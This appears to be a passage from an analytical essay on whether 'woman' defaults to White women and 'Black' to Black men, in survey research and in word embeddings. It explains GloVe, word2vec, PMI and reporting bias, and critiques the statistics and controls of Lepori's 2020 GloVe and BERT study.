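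Researchers' own habits make the second possibility a serious one. Hudson and colleagues cite a count from 2000 in which fewer than 20% of psychology studies on race or racism included gender or women. By 2006, fewer than 10% of publications on gender included race or racism. They add that psychologists often write "women" when their participants were White women, but name both race and gender when they study Black people. These defaults in how researchers write and choose materials are some of the clearest examples of "woman" standing for "White woman".

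The charge goes too far as a claim about participants, at least for surveys of stated attitudes. If people thought only of Black men when rating "Black people", those ratings should have correlated far more strongly with their ratings of Black men than with their ratings of Black women. In the survey by Phills and colleagues, the two correlations differed by only 0.07, so people's stated attitudes to Black people seem to concern both men and women, with a slight tilt toward men. The survey did not test whether ratings of "women" were closer to ratings of White women or Black women, and it does not cover the timed tests that Goff and Kahn had in mind.

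### Is "Black woman" the sum of its parts?

A researcher might avoid the problem by measuring attitudes to Black people and to women separately, with each test covering everyone in the group. How people combine concepts would then determine whether the researcher could infer anything about Black women from the two results together.

Philosophers call a concept compositional if its content follows from its parts and how they combine. "Black woman" is compositional in one sense, since anyone who knows both words knows whom the phrase applies to. Prototypes combine less predictably. In a standard example, a goldfish is a typical pet fish but neither a typical pet nor a particularly typical fish, so the prototype of "pet fish" is not simply an average of the prototypes of "pet" and "fish".

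Stereotypes of Black women may be similar. Chamberlain and colleagues cite research in which adults saw Black girls as more mature and more knowledgeable about sex than White girls or Black boys. One participant recalled that when she was in sixth grade, at about 11 or 12, a school nurse asked her aunt whether the girl was sexually active. Adding attitudes toward White girls to attitudes toward Black boys would not obviously produce that question. Chamberlain and colleagues take Crenshaw's main insight to be that combined oppression can differ in kind and not only in amount.

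Billups and colleagues tested whether the effects of race and gender simply add up. They recruited 1,440 people in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant rated how society regards nine social roles, such as rich or homeless people, on ten scales. Some participants saw the roles with no race or gender label, and others saw the same label on every role. Because nobody saw more than one label, participants could not compare Black people with White people or women with men.

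The researchers reduced the ten scales to a few underlying dimensions, the two most important being good–bad and strong–weak. The table shows how far each label moved the ratings from those of unlabeled roles.

| Label | Good–bad | Strong–weak |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.22 | No reliable change |
| White | +0.14 (borderline) | No reliable change |
| Female | No reliable change | −0.29 |
| Male | No reliable change | +0.43 |
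| White male | +0.20 | +0.41 |
| White female | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Black male | −0.27 | +0.36 |
| Black female | 0.00 (not reliable) | −0.08 (not reliable) |

Ratings of roles labeled "Black female" did not differ reliably from ratings of roles with no label. If the effects of the two labels had added up, as they did for the other three combinations, these roles would have been rated both worse and weaker. Billups and colleagues conclude that combining the two labels in effect erases both, so that Black women are not seen through stereotypes of women or of Black people.

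The ratings for Black women matched those for unlabeled roles, but "invisible" is only one way to describe that result. Intersectional invisibility holds that the default person is a White man and that Black women are furthest from that default. If participants had pictured White men when they saw no label, adding "White male" should have changed little, yet it made the roles seem better and stronger. Some stereotypes of Black women may also cancel others out, which would leave the average unchanged without making anyone invisible.

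The same figures allow a rough test of the two-part claim, and they clearly support neither part. If people read "Black" as "Black male", the label "Black" should have made roles seem stronger, as "Black male" did. It had no reliable effect on strength, although it lowered the good–bad rating by almost as much as "Black male" did. If people read "female" as "White female", the label "female" should have raised the good–bad rating by about 0.20, but it did not reliably do so. On strength, however, "female" was closer to "White female" than to "Black female".

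A weakness of both halves of the test is that naming a gender probably makes people think about gender more than silently assuming one does, so someone who pictured a Black man on reading "Black" might still not have rated the role as stronger. Such ratings can show that the single and combined labels are not interchangeable, but they cannot rule out a default that affects whom people picture but not the ratings they give.

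## How word co-occurrence could give a category a default

If a program that learns word meanings from text treats "woman" as White, it must have learned this from the words that appear around "woman". The argument from discourse depends on such a program giving a category the meaning of whichever members people write about most. This is partly right, but the words directly before "woman" can have the opposite effect.

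Embeddings rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, illustrate it with the invented word "balak". Someone who hears that Joe boils water in the balak for his morning tea can guess that it is something like a kettle, because "kettle" also appears near "boiled", "water" and "tea". In the embeddings they used, the cosine similarity of "scientist" is 0.77 with "researcher", 0.20 with "smart" and 0.04 with "instead". Two words can have a high cosine similarity without ever appearing in the same sentence, as long as similar words surround them.

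### From counts to vectors

In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) start by counting how often words appear near each other in a corpus, a large collection of text. They look at the ten words on either side of each word. An adjacent word adds 1 to the pair's count, a word two places away adds 1/2, and a word ten places away adds 1/10. In "a Black woman", for example, "Black" and "woman" are adjacent, so their count goes up by 1.

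The program then gives every word two vectors of random numbers, one for when it is the word in the middle and one for when it is a neighbor. It adjusts these numbers until, for each pair of words i and j that co-occur,

wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

Here Xᵢⱼ is the count for the pair, wᵢ is the first word's vector, and w̃ⱼ is the second word's neighbor vector. The dot is the dot product, the sum of products in the numerator of the cosine formula. The two b terms are single numbers that can account for how common each word is. Pairs with counts below 100 get less weight, because rare co-occurrences are noisy. At the end, the program adds each word's two vectors to get its embedding.

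Pennington and colleagues use the words "ice" and "steam" to explain why this captures meaning. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" was about a twelfth as likely. "Water" and "fashion" were about equally likely to appear near either, so they do little to distinguish the two. Similarly, the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" depends mainly on words that appear more often near one than the other.

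The other widely used program, word2vec, learns directly from the text instead of building a table of counts. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes a version called skip-gram, which learns to predict each word's neighbors. Comparing the right answer with every other word in the vocabulary would take too long, so the paper uses a shortcut called negative sampling. For each real pair, the program draws a few words at random and learns to tell the real neighbor from the random ones by raising the dot product for the real pair and lowering it for the random pairs. With a large corpus, two to five random words are enough.

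### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts are a poor guide to meaning because common words appear near everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI = log (observed / expected), where expected = n(w) × n(c) / N

"Observed" is the number of pairs in the corpus with word w and neighbor c. The number expected by chance is calculated from n(w), the number of pairs with w as the word, n(c), the number with c as the neighbor, and N, the total number of pairs. PMI is zero if w and c occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, and positive if they occur together more often.

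Suppose a corpus yields a million pairs, and "woman" is the word in 1,000 of them. These numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Neighbor | All pairs | Pairs with "woman" | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 50,000 | 60 | 50 | 0.18 |
| "pregnant" | 200 | 10 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| A very rare word | 2 | 1 | 0.002 | 6.2 |

"The" has the highest count but a PMI close to zero. However, PMI only partly corrects for word frequency, because it exaggerates the importance of rare words. The last row has the highest score even though it is based on a single co-occurrence.

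*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that skip-gram with negative sampling implicitly computes PMI. At the training optimum, the dot product of a word's vector and a neighbor's vector equals the pair's PMI minus log k, where k is the number of random words sampled for each real pair. This assumes the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every pair exactly. With a few hundred dimensions, the fit is approximate, and it is best for frequent pairs.

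GloVe is similar. It would fit something very close to PMI if its b terms equaled the logarithms of the word frequencies, as Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) point out in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*. But GloVe learns these terms from the data, so they can take other values.

PMI corrects for word frequency, which undermines the simplest version of the argument from discourse, that "woman" moves toward White women because texts mention more of them. If one woman's name is ten times as common in the corpus as another's, it will also tend to appear about ten times as often near "woman", and PMI cancels the difference. The number of White women mentioned can still matter, but less directly.

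### What writers leave unsaid

How often people write about something can differ greatly from how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call this reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 0.7 million times. They attribute this partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as necessary and no more. People say "a blue pencil" but rarely "a yellow pencil", because listeners expect pencils to be yellow.

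Their figures for hair color resemble those for race. "Brown hair" is more common in text than "red hair", but only by about 1.6 to 1, far less than the actual ratio of brown-haired to red-haired people. The majority's label appears more often overall, but each member of the minority is more likely to be labeled.

Descriptions of photographs are good evidence of when people mention race, because researchers can see who is in the picture even if the text doesn't say. Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, studied English descriptions of photographs by online workers, who used words such as "black" and "asian" much more often than "white" or "caucasian". According to Motherboard, a technology news site, the workers called White babies just "babies" but often mentioned the race of Black babies.

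*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) then compared English, Dutch and German descriptions of 1,014 of the photographs. In Dutch and German, workers called people white only to contrast them with someone of another ethnicity in the same picture. The English descriptions had only five exceptions.

The unmarked group depends on who is writing. Van Miltenburg and colleagues cite a study in which English-speaking workers described a woman as Asian, while Chinese workers described the same woman as middle-aged. They also suggest that workers add some of the labels because they need something to write about a dull photograph. Workers sometimes indicate indirectly that a person is White, with words such as "blonde". A model could learn from such clues even if the word "white" never appears.

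Experiments on conversation suggest that the audience matters too. *When race and gender go without saying* (2007) reports that people named race and gender most when these were atypical or when the speaker and listener didn't share them. A magazine with mostly Black readers may therefore have little reason to label a Black woman as Black. The same finding suggests that writers will state gender more often for Black women than for Black men, if they see Black women as less typical Black people. The photograph studies are about race, though, so there is less evidence for this prediction.

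Who gets mentioned matters as well as how writers describe them. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) labeled the skin color and apparent gender of 28,315 people in COCO, a popular collection of captioned photographs. Lighter-skinned people were 7.5 times as common as darker-skinned people, and men were twice as common as women. If the two imbalances were independent, lighter-skinned men would outnumber darker-skinned women by about 15 to 1. The actual ratio was 23 to 1, which suggests that darker-skinned people in COCO are more often male than lighter-skinned people are. Skin color is only a rough guide to race, but an imbalance like this could make "Black" lean male more than "White" does.

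### Coverage and marking in an invented example

When writers leave race out, whom they mean by "woman" depends on how many women of each race the text mentions (coverage) and how often it states their race (marking). The same applies to "Black" and gender.

The table shows two separate invented corpora, one for each half of the claim, so they contain different numbers of Black women.

| Corpus | Group | Mentions | Race or gender stated | Mentions left unmarked |
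|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | White women | 700 | 2% | 686 |
| Women | Black women | 300 | 40% | 180 |
| Black people | Black men | 600 | 40% | 360 |
| Black people | Black women | 400 | 70% | 120 |

White women are 70% of the women mentioned but 79% of those whose race isn't stated (686 of 866). Men are 60% of the Black people mentioned but 75% of those whose gender isn't stated (360 of 480). Coverage alone would give 70% and 60%, so marking some groups' race or gender more often than others' adds 9 points for "woman" and 15 for "Black".

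The odds that a woman mentioned without her race is White are the coverage ratio times the marking ratio. White women outnumber Black women by 2.33 to 1, and a mention of a White woman is 1.63 times as likely to leave race out (98% against 60%), so the odds are 3.8 to 1, or 79%. For "Black" used without a gender, the odds that the person is male are 1.5 times 2, which is 3 to 1, or 75%.

Here, the White share of unmarked women depends far more on how often writers label Black women than on how often they label White women. It would rise from 79.2% to only 79.5% if they never labeled White women, but to 96% if they labeled 90% of Black women.

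Whether 79% or 75% indicates a default depends on the baseline. In the United States, White women make up about 84% of Black and White women combined, so this corpus underrepresents them, and marking only partly makes up for it. Men are slightly less than half of Black Americans, so coverage and marking both push "Black" toward men.

In English, gender is also harder to leave out than race. A journalist can write a long article about a woman without indicating her race, but an article about a Black lawyer will probably use "he" or "she" within a sentence or two. A program can therefore learn the gender balance of Black people in its corpus from pronouns, even when nobody writes "Black man" or "Black woman".

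### Shared contexts and adjacent words

Static embeddings cannot use the 79% figure. They have one vector for "woman", which the program learns from all 1,000 mentions, including those that say "Black woman". The White share of all 1,000 mentions is still 70%.

The main exception would be a program that treats "Black woman" as a single unit. Mikolov and colleagues did this for phrases such as "New York Times", joining words that occur together unusually often given how common each word is. If a program joined both "Black woman" and "White woman", it would learn the meaning of "woman" only from mentions without a racial label.

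Otherwise, coverage and marking affect the vector in different ways. Coverage works through shared contexts, the words that tend to surround both "woman" and the names of particular women. Suppose a corpus mentions equal numbers of men and women, and 70% of each are White. All the White people live in Northton and all the Black people in Southton, and every mention of a person includes the town and a pronoun. The table gives each word's PMI with three neighbors, with negative values replaced by zero, as is common. It leaves out race labels for now.

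| Word | "she" | "Northton" | "Southton" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "woman" | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| A White woman's name | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0 |
| A Black woman's name | 0.69 | 0 | 1.20 |

"Woman" has no special association with either town, because women are no more likely than men to live in Northton. But if we treat each row as a vector, "woman" has a cosine of 0.89 with the White woman's name and 0.50 with the Black woman's name. Southton is the rarer town, so living there is more distinctive, which makes the Black woman's name less similar to "woman".

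"Woman" is no closer to White women's names than to Black women's names if the corpus mentions as many Black people as White people. When White people are the majority, "woman" is closer to White women's names, and "man" shows exactly the same gap with men's names. So a higher similarity between "woman" and White women's names might only reflect which group is larger.

Marking affects which words are adjacent, and it associates "woman" more strongly with "Black" instead. In the corpus with 700 White and 300 Black women, "Black woman" occurs 120 times and "White woman" only 14. "Black" appears beside "woman" almost nine times as often as "White" does, although most of the women are White. If "black" and "white" are equally common overall, the PMI between "woman" and "black" is higher than that between "woman" and "white" by log(120/14), or about 2.1.

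This affects GloVe more directly than word2vec. Because GloVe adds each word's two vectors together, the dot product between two embeddings has four parts:

(wₓ + w̃ₓ) · (wᵧ + w̃ᵧ) = [wₓ · wᵧ + w̃ₓ · w̃ᵧ] + [wₓ · w̃ᵧ + w̃ₓ · wᵧ]

Levy and colleagues explain that the first bracket measures whether the two words appear in similar contexts, and the second whether they appear near each other. People who use word2vec usually keep only the first vector for each word, which removes the second bracket. But adjacency still affects the result. In "a Black woman walked into the shop", "Black" and "woman" share almost all their other neighbors, so the phrase also makes their contexts more similar.

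Marking also works against the claim that "Black" is read as male. In the invented corpus of Black people, "Black woman" occurs 280 times and "Black man" 240 times, even though most of the people are men. PMI could widen this gap, because "man" is often the more common word. For example, van Miltenburg and colleagues studied English photograph descriptions, of which 760 began with "A man" and 367 with "A woman". If "man" were twice as common as "woman" in the invented corpus, the PMI with "Black" would be higher for "woman" by log(2 × 280/240), or about 0.85. "He" would still appear near "Black" more often than "she", so "Black" could come out as male in a test with pronouns but female in a test with "man" and "woman".

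### Why names and labels can disagree

Tests of whether "woman" is read as White can give opposite results for the same embeddings, depending on how they represent White and Black women. Tests that use first names mostly measure shared contexts, which favor White women in a corpus where White people are the majority. Using the words "white" and "black" instead also picks up the effect of adjacent words, which favors Black women.

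The two effects are partly linked. If articles about Black women often use the word "Black", it will appear near their names as well as near "woman". "Woman" and those names then share "Black" as a context, which brings their representations closer together. Frequent marking can therefore shrink the gap in a test that uses only names.

Another problem with labels is that "black" and "white" are also ordinary color words. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large collection of text for training language models, therefore counted phrases such as "black man" and "white woman". The four words most strongly associated with the phrases for Black people were "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary". Words near the phrases were negative on average for every racial group. The paper suggests this is because news articles often use such phrases to describe suspects.

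Writers use race labels when they think race is worth mentioning. Names have the advantage of appearing in a much wider range of text, including wedding announcements and football results. But names also vary by age and social class, and rare names have less reliable vectors because the program has seen fewer examples of them. A difference between two sets of names may have little to do with race unless the researcher matches the sets for age, class and frequency.

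Labels can mislead in newer models too. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) suspect that some bias tests are distorted because ordinary text rarely uses the explicit label "White" (*Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*).

### When a model reads the whole sentence

A contextualized model produces a different vector for "woman" in "a Black woman" than in "a woman". It can therefore learn that "Black" often comes before "woman" without treating every woman as Black. For such a model, the 79% and 75% figures are relevant to what it infers when a sentence doesn't mention race or gender.

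The model can learn this because later text often provides clues. A story that begins with "a woman" may go on to mention her name, her hair or her neighborhood, and a model that predicts these details well has in effect estimated the racial makeup of the unmarked women. In the invented corpus, 79% of unmarked women are White, so a model that treated them as White 95% of the time would have a default that its training text doesn't fully explain.

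Research on object colors shows that models can learn things writers leave out. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that writers are less likely to mention an object's color when it has one typical color than when it comes in several. A program that only counts phrases could therefore get typical colors wrong. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that language models were better at judging common things that people rarely mention, but also overestimated very rare ones. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that larger models such as GPT-3 and PaLM identified typical colors much better than smaller ones and came closer to human judgments.

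*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) is more pessimistic about whether greater scale will solve the problem in models that combine images and text.

For race, overcoming reporting bias could make a default more likely. A program that only counts phrases might associate bananas with green, because people write "green banana" and rarely "yellow banana". A better model would infer that a banana of unstated color is probably yellow. By the same reasoning, it would infer that a woman of unstated race is probably White. In the invented corpus, that guess would be reasonable but wrong for 21% of the unmarked women.

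Models seem to have learned to leave Whiteness unstated. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared what models wrote about pictures of Black and White people. The models often used "Black" or "African-American" for Black people but did not describe White people as "white" or "Caucasian". This is evidence about how models write, which may not match how they interpret mentions of people in someone else's text.

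Dawkins (2021), in *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference*, tested what a model infers about gender. The model classified whether a second sentence followed from "A person prepared a meal", contradicted it or did neither. It gave a 93% probability that "He prepared a meal" followed, but only 24% for "She prepared a meal". Neither sentence follows, since the person could be of any gender.

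The model used GloVe vectors as its input, but Dawkins found that no existing measure of gender bias in such vectors predicted the size of the effect across different versions of them. Methods for removing bias from the vectors did not correct the effect either. Distances between word vectors may therefore be a poor guide to the defaults a model applies when it processes a sentence.

Dawkins's example doesn't mention race, so it can't show whether models treat "Black" as more male than "White". Replacing "a person" with "a Black person" and then "a White person" would test this directly. Whether models treat "woman" as White is harder to test this way, because the second sentence would have to say "a White woman", and the label's rarity might affect a model's output as well as its meaning does.

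## A direct test in GloVe and BERT embeddings

In 2020, Lepori tested GloVe vectors from Wikipedia and news text, along with vectors from BERT, and concluded that both kinds of embedding represent "woman" as implicitly White and "Black" as implicitly male. In GloVe, White women's names are much closer than Black women's names to words such as "she" and "mother". The other differences are much smaller, and the study lacks the comparisons needed to tell whether they reflect a default or something simpler, such as some names being more common than others.

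### How the test works

The method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), comes from neuroscience. A brain and a computer model have no parts in common, so researchers cannot compare them neuron by neuron. Instead, they compare distances, as Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. For example, researchers test whether two pictures that produce similar activity in the brain also get similar vectors in the model. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* offers an analogy with city maps. Madison, Wisconsin, is far smaller than São Paulo, but the two could still have similar layouts.

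Lepori used RSA to compare the distances between word vectors with two idealized patterns. To test whether "female" is closer to White women than to Black women in GloVe, the procedure was:

1. Draw 10 Black women's names, 10 White women's names and 10 female words, and compute the distance between every pair of the 30 items. That makes 435 distances.
2. Write down a pattern in which Black women's names belong with the female words and White women's names do not. Pairs that belong together get a distance of 0 and all other pairs get 1. Then write down the opposite pattern, with White women's names belonging with the female words.
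3. Score each pattern by how well it correlates with the real distances.
4. Repeat this for 100 samples and apply a sign test, which counts how often one pattern beats the other.

Steps 1 and 3 use Spearman correlation, which ranks the numbers in each of two lists and measures how well the rankings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. The distance between two vectors is 1 minus their Spearman correlation.

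An invented example with one item of each kind shows how the scoring works. Tied values share the average of their ranks.

| Pair | Real distance (rank) | Pattern tying group 1 to the concept (rank) | Pattern tying group 2 to the concept (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 and group 2 | 0.6 (3) | 1 (2.5) | 1 (2.5) |
| Group 1 and concept | 0.3 (1) | 0 (1) | 1 (2.5) |
| Group 2 and concept | 0.5 (2) | 1 (2.5) | 0 (1) |

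The real distances have a correlation of 0.87 with the pattern that ties group 1 to the concept, and 0 with the other. The first correlation is higher because group 1 is closer to the concept (0.3 against 0.5). The highest possible correlation here is 0.87, because a pattern with only two values cannot fully match three different distances. With 30 items, the maximum is about 0.86.

The two patterns agree about the distance between the groups, so that distance cannot affect which one wins. The same holds with 30 items. The patterns differ only on the 200 pairs that join a group item to a concept word, and the gap between their scores works out as

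score 1 − score 2 ≈ 0.0037 × (R₂ − R₁)

where R₁ is the average rank of the distances between group 1 and the concept, and R₂ is the same for group 2. For all its machinery, then, the test comes down to which group is closer to the concept words on average. A gap of 0.1 between the scores means that one group's distances rank about 27 places lower than the other's, out of 435. The largest possible gap is 335 places.

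Nili and colleagues advise against using Spearman's correlation for patterns with many ties, because it can score them higher than a true, more detailed pattern. That matters little here, since both patterns have the same number of ties.

### What the study found

Lepori used 13 first names for each group, including Lakisha and Tamika for Black women and Emily and Claire for White women. Three of the seven tests checked whether the names carry any information about gender. The last column below converts the published scores into places, assuming the scores are averages over the 100 samples.

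| Vectors | Group 1 | Group 2 | Concept | Score 1 | Score 2 | Closer to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe (check) | Black women's names | Black men's names | Female | .375 | .176 | Black women, by 54 places |
| GloVe | Black women's names | White women's names | Female | .091 | .669 | White women, by 157 |
| GloVe | Black women's names | Black men's names | Black | .174 | .298 | Black men, by 34 |
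| BERT (check) | Black women's names | Black men's names | Female | .116 | .323 | Black men, by 56 |
| BERT (check) | White women's names | White men's names | Female | .373 | .020 | White women, by 96 |
| BERT | Sentences about Black women | Sentences about White women | Female | .050 | .110 | White women, by 16 |
| BERT | Sentences about Black women | Sentences about Black men | Black | .253 | .289 | Black men, by 10 |

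GloVe passed its check because Black women's names were closer to the female words than Black men's names were. BERT passed with White names but failed with Black ones, since names such as Darnell and Tyrone were closer to "she" and "mother" than names such as Keisha and Latoya were. Lepori concluded that BERT's vectors for Black women's names contain too little information to be useful, and switched to sentences.

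The study used template sentences such as "The Black woman is here". For the female concept, it took BERT's vector for "Black" from sentences about Black women and its vector for "White" from sentences about White women, then compared both with the vectors for words such as "girl" in "The girl is there". For the Black concept, it took the vectors for words such as "woman" and "man" from sentences about Black women and Black men, then compared them with the vector for "Black" in sentences such as "Here is a Black person".

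The BERT tests compare single words inside a phrase. In the female test, "White" in "White woman" is slightly closer to "woman" than "Black" in "Black woman" is. This does not show which race, if any, BERT associates with "a woman" by default.

Names and race labels can give opposite results, but here both favored White women. The gap was about ten times smaller with labels. The study also used different models for the two tests, so it can't show whether the labels made the gap smaller.

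### From "closer to female" to "implicitly White"

Lepori describes the main result in two ways: the embeddings represent Black women as less feminine than White women, and they represent the female category as implicitly White. In one sense these are the same finding. Distance is symmetric, so if White women's names are closer to "woman", then "woman" is closer to White women's names. On a literal vector reading, the claim holds for GloVe.

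But the gap would also appear if White women's names were closer to common words in general. Comparing the same names with male words would test this. If "Emily" is also closer than "Lakisha" to "he" and "father", the gap has little to do with femaleness.

The study also does not test "man". If most people in the text are White, "man" could be closer to White men's names by the same amount, and the result would not be specific to "woman". Comparing White and Black men's names with words such as "he" and "father" would test this. Lepori had both lists of names but did not report this comparison.

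The BERT sentences have the same problem. "White" might be closer than "Black" to "man" as well as to "woman", or closer to most nouns.

### Common and rare names

In the English Wikipedia of 2017, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted how often each of several thousand US first names appeared. The typical (median) counts were:

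| Names | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,566 | 21,857 |
| White | 5,968 | 28,455 |

White women's names were therefore almost four times as common as Black women's, and Black men's names were 14 times as common as Black women's. These counts are not for Lepori's 13 names per group, but GloVe was trained partly on Wikipedia, so the same imbalance probably affects those shorter lists. If so, Black women's names were rarer than the names they were compared with in both of the main GloVe tests, and they scored lower in both.

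Frequency matters because embeddings tend to place words near others of similar frequency. "She", "her" and "mother" are among the most common words in English, so White women's names could be closer to these words partly because the names are also common.

Differences in word frequency can produce an entire finding of apparent prejudice. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, trained word2vec on tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas and measured how much closer White names were than Black names to pleasant words. These scores correlated with five measures of racial hostility or segregation in the same areas. None of the five correlations remained statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared in the tweets, because the scores mostly measured how rare the names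 were.

Frequency can also have the opposite effect. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023), Valentini and Fernandez Slezak found that GloVe tends to make rare words look female and common words look male, even after they shuffled the text to remove any real associations. This could have helped Black women's names pass the GloVe check against the more common Black men's names. But their measure compares closeness to female words with closeness to male words, while Lepori measured only closeness to female words, so the size of any such effect here is unknown.

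The simplest solution would be to match the names for frequency. Lepori instead dropped names that are also ordinary words, dropped one that was missing from GloVe's text, and randomly cut the longer lists until all four had 13 names. A gap of 157 places is large, and frequency may well explain only part of it, but we can't tell how much without matched names.

BERT's failed check casts doubt on the whole approach. Black men's names were closer than Black women's to the female words, but BERT is unlikely to represent Tyrone as a more feminine name than Keisha. Closeness to "she" and "mother" must therefore reflect something besides femaleness, and frequency is an obvious candidate. If such a factor can outweigh gender in BERT, it could also produce a gap between White and Black women's names in GloVe.

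BERT also splits rare words into pieces, each with its own vector. Wolfe and Caliskan found that the models they tested, including BERT, were more likely to split women's names and non-White names. Lepori doesn't explain how the study handled split names, so the weak vectors might partly reflect how it combined the vectors of the pieces.

Wolfe and Caliskan also found that vectors for rare names change less from sentence to sentence, which is consistent with BERT having little information about them. They attributed this to overfitting, in which a model fits too closely to a few examples. Part of their evidence was a comparison between model layers, but a bug had affected it, and the result disappeared in the corrected analysis in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022).

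Newer models still split some groups' names into pieces more often than others'. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined the vocabularies of 12 language models, including GPT-5. Of the White men's names, 64.8% were a single token in at least one model, compared with 35.1% of White women's, 25.2% of Black men's and 12.1% of Black women's. Large gaps remained after they adjusted for name frequency and length. Anyone who repeats the name tests on a current model will have to account for these gaps as well.

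### Country names as a stand-in for "Black"

The GloVe test of whether "Black" is read as male required single words that mean "Black" without implying a gender. Lepori chose "Black", "Africa" and the names of ten countries: Jamaica, Haiti, Nigeria, Ethiopia, Somalia, Ghana, Barbados, Kenya, Liberia and the Bahamas. These come from the Census Bureau's definition of "Black or African American", which gives nationalities as examples.

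This makes the test mainly about countries. It shows that names such as Jamal and Terrell are closer to "Nigeria" and "Barbados" than names such as Latisha and Imani are. The names are typical of Black Americans, most of whom do not come from any of these countries, so closeness to "Ghana" is a doubtful measure of how Black a name seems.

Men's names of any race may also lie closer to the names of countries. Much of the text these GloVe vectors were trained on is news, which mentions countries mostly in stories about politics, war and sport, and most of the people in those stories are men. Some of the men's names on the list, such as Hakim, Kareem and Malik, are also common in Muslim countries and probably appear often in foreign news. The same is true of Aisha on the women's list, but news reports name fewer women than men.

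The study could have checked this by comparing its existing lists of White men's and White women's names with the same 12 words, but Lepori did not report this test. If Brad and Greg are also about 34 places closer than Emily and Anne to "Nigeria", the result has nothing to do with "Black". If White names show no such gap, the claim that "Black" is read as male gains support.

One of the 12 concept words, "Kenya", was also on the original list of Black women's names. Lepori removed it from the names because it has another meaning. That was sensible, since the name and the concept word would have had the same vector, but the overlap shows how much the result can depend on which words represent a group.

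The BERT test uses "Black person" and "Black people" instead of countries, which is much closer to the claim. But it has the smallest gap in the study, at 10 places out of 435, and it has no White comparison either. "Man" in "White man" might be closer to "White" in "White person" than "woman" in "White woman" is, in which case the result would again be about men in general. This is plausible because all the concept sentences contain "person" or "people". BERT adjusts each word's vector to the words around it, so the vector for "Black" in "Black person" carries some of the meaning of "person". If "person" leans male, "Black person" will too.

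Another problem is that GloVe and the version of BERT in the sentence tests convert text to lower case, so "Black" has the same starting vector as the color. In GloVe, this affects only one of the 12 concept words. In BERT, a sentence such as "The Black woman is here" makes clear that the word describes a person, but the model still learned its vectors for "black" and "white" partly from text about coffee and paint. This could explain the small difference between the two words in the female test.

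### What the p-values mean

All seven differences in the study are statistically significant, with p-values below .001. This mainly shows that the results don't depend on exactly which of the chosen words were sampled.

The sign test treats the 100 samples as independent, but they are not. Each one includes 10 of a group's 13 names, so any two samples share at least seven of them. They also share nearly all the concept words, which come from lists of only 11 female words and 12 Black ones. If Black women's names happen to be farther from the concept in one sample, they will probably be farther in most of the others.

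To get a p-value below .001, about 67 of the 100 samples must favor the same group. Suppose someone split 26 names from a single group at random into two lists of 13 and ran this test. The lists would differ a little by chance, and the overlapping samples would repeat that difference. A rough calculation, which assumes that the names' distances from the concept follow a normal distribution, suggests that the test would give p < .001 about four times in five. For the tests with names, significance is therefore almost no evidence of a difference between the groups. More samples would shrink the p-value further without adding any new names.

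Resampling or shuffling the names would be a better way to do this. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) point out that pairwise distances are not independent, because each item contributes to many of them. To draw conclusions about items outside the experiment, they use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new list of the same length from the original items, allowing repeats, and measures how much the result varies. Here, a bootstrap would give a margin of error for the gap of 157 places and for the gap of 10. Shuffling names between the two groups would also show how large a gap arises by chance.

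I suspect the GloVe result for women would hold up in such a test, but the smaller gaps might not. If a gap did hold up, that would show that it extends to other names of the same kind, but it would not rule out frequency as the cause.

Nili and colleagues make a related point about RSA in neuroscience. Many models explain some of what happens in a brain region, so finding one that does is "a very low bar", and progress comes from comparing many models. Lepori compared only two patterns, both quite extreme, and acknowledged that neither should fit the embeddings well. If "woman" had no default, one would expect a pattern in which both groups belong with the concept. Lepori did not include that pattern, so the comparison had to favor one of the other two even if there was no default.

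### The study's own limitations and later work

Lepori names several limitations. The tests treat race and gender as binary and leave out everyone who does not fit. First names are an imperfect sign of race, and people's impressions of them also reflect things such as education. The list of countries is incomplete. The method can provide evidence of bias but not of its absence. Lepori does not list the missing comparisons with men and with White names, which are a more serious problem for the two-part claim.

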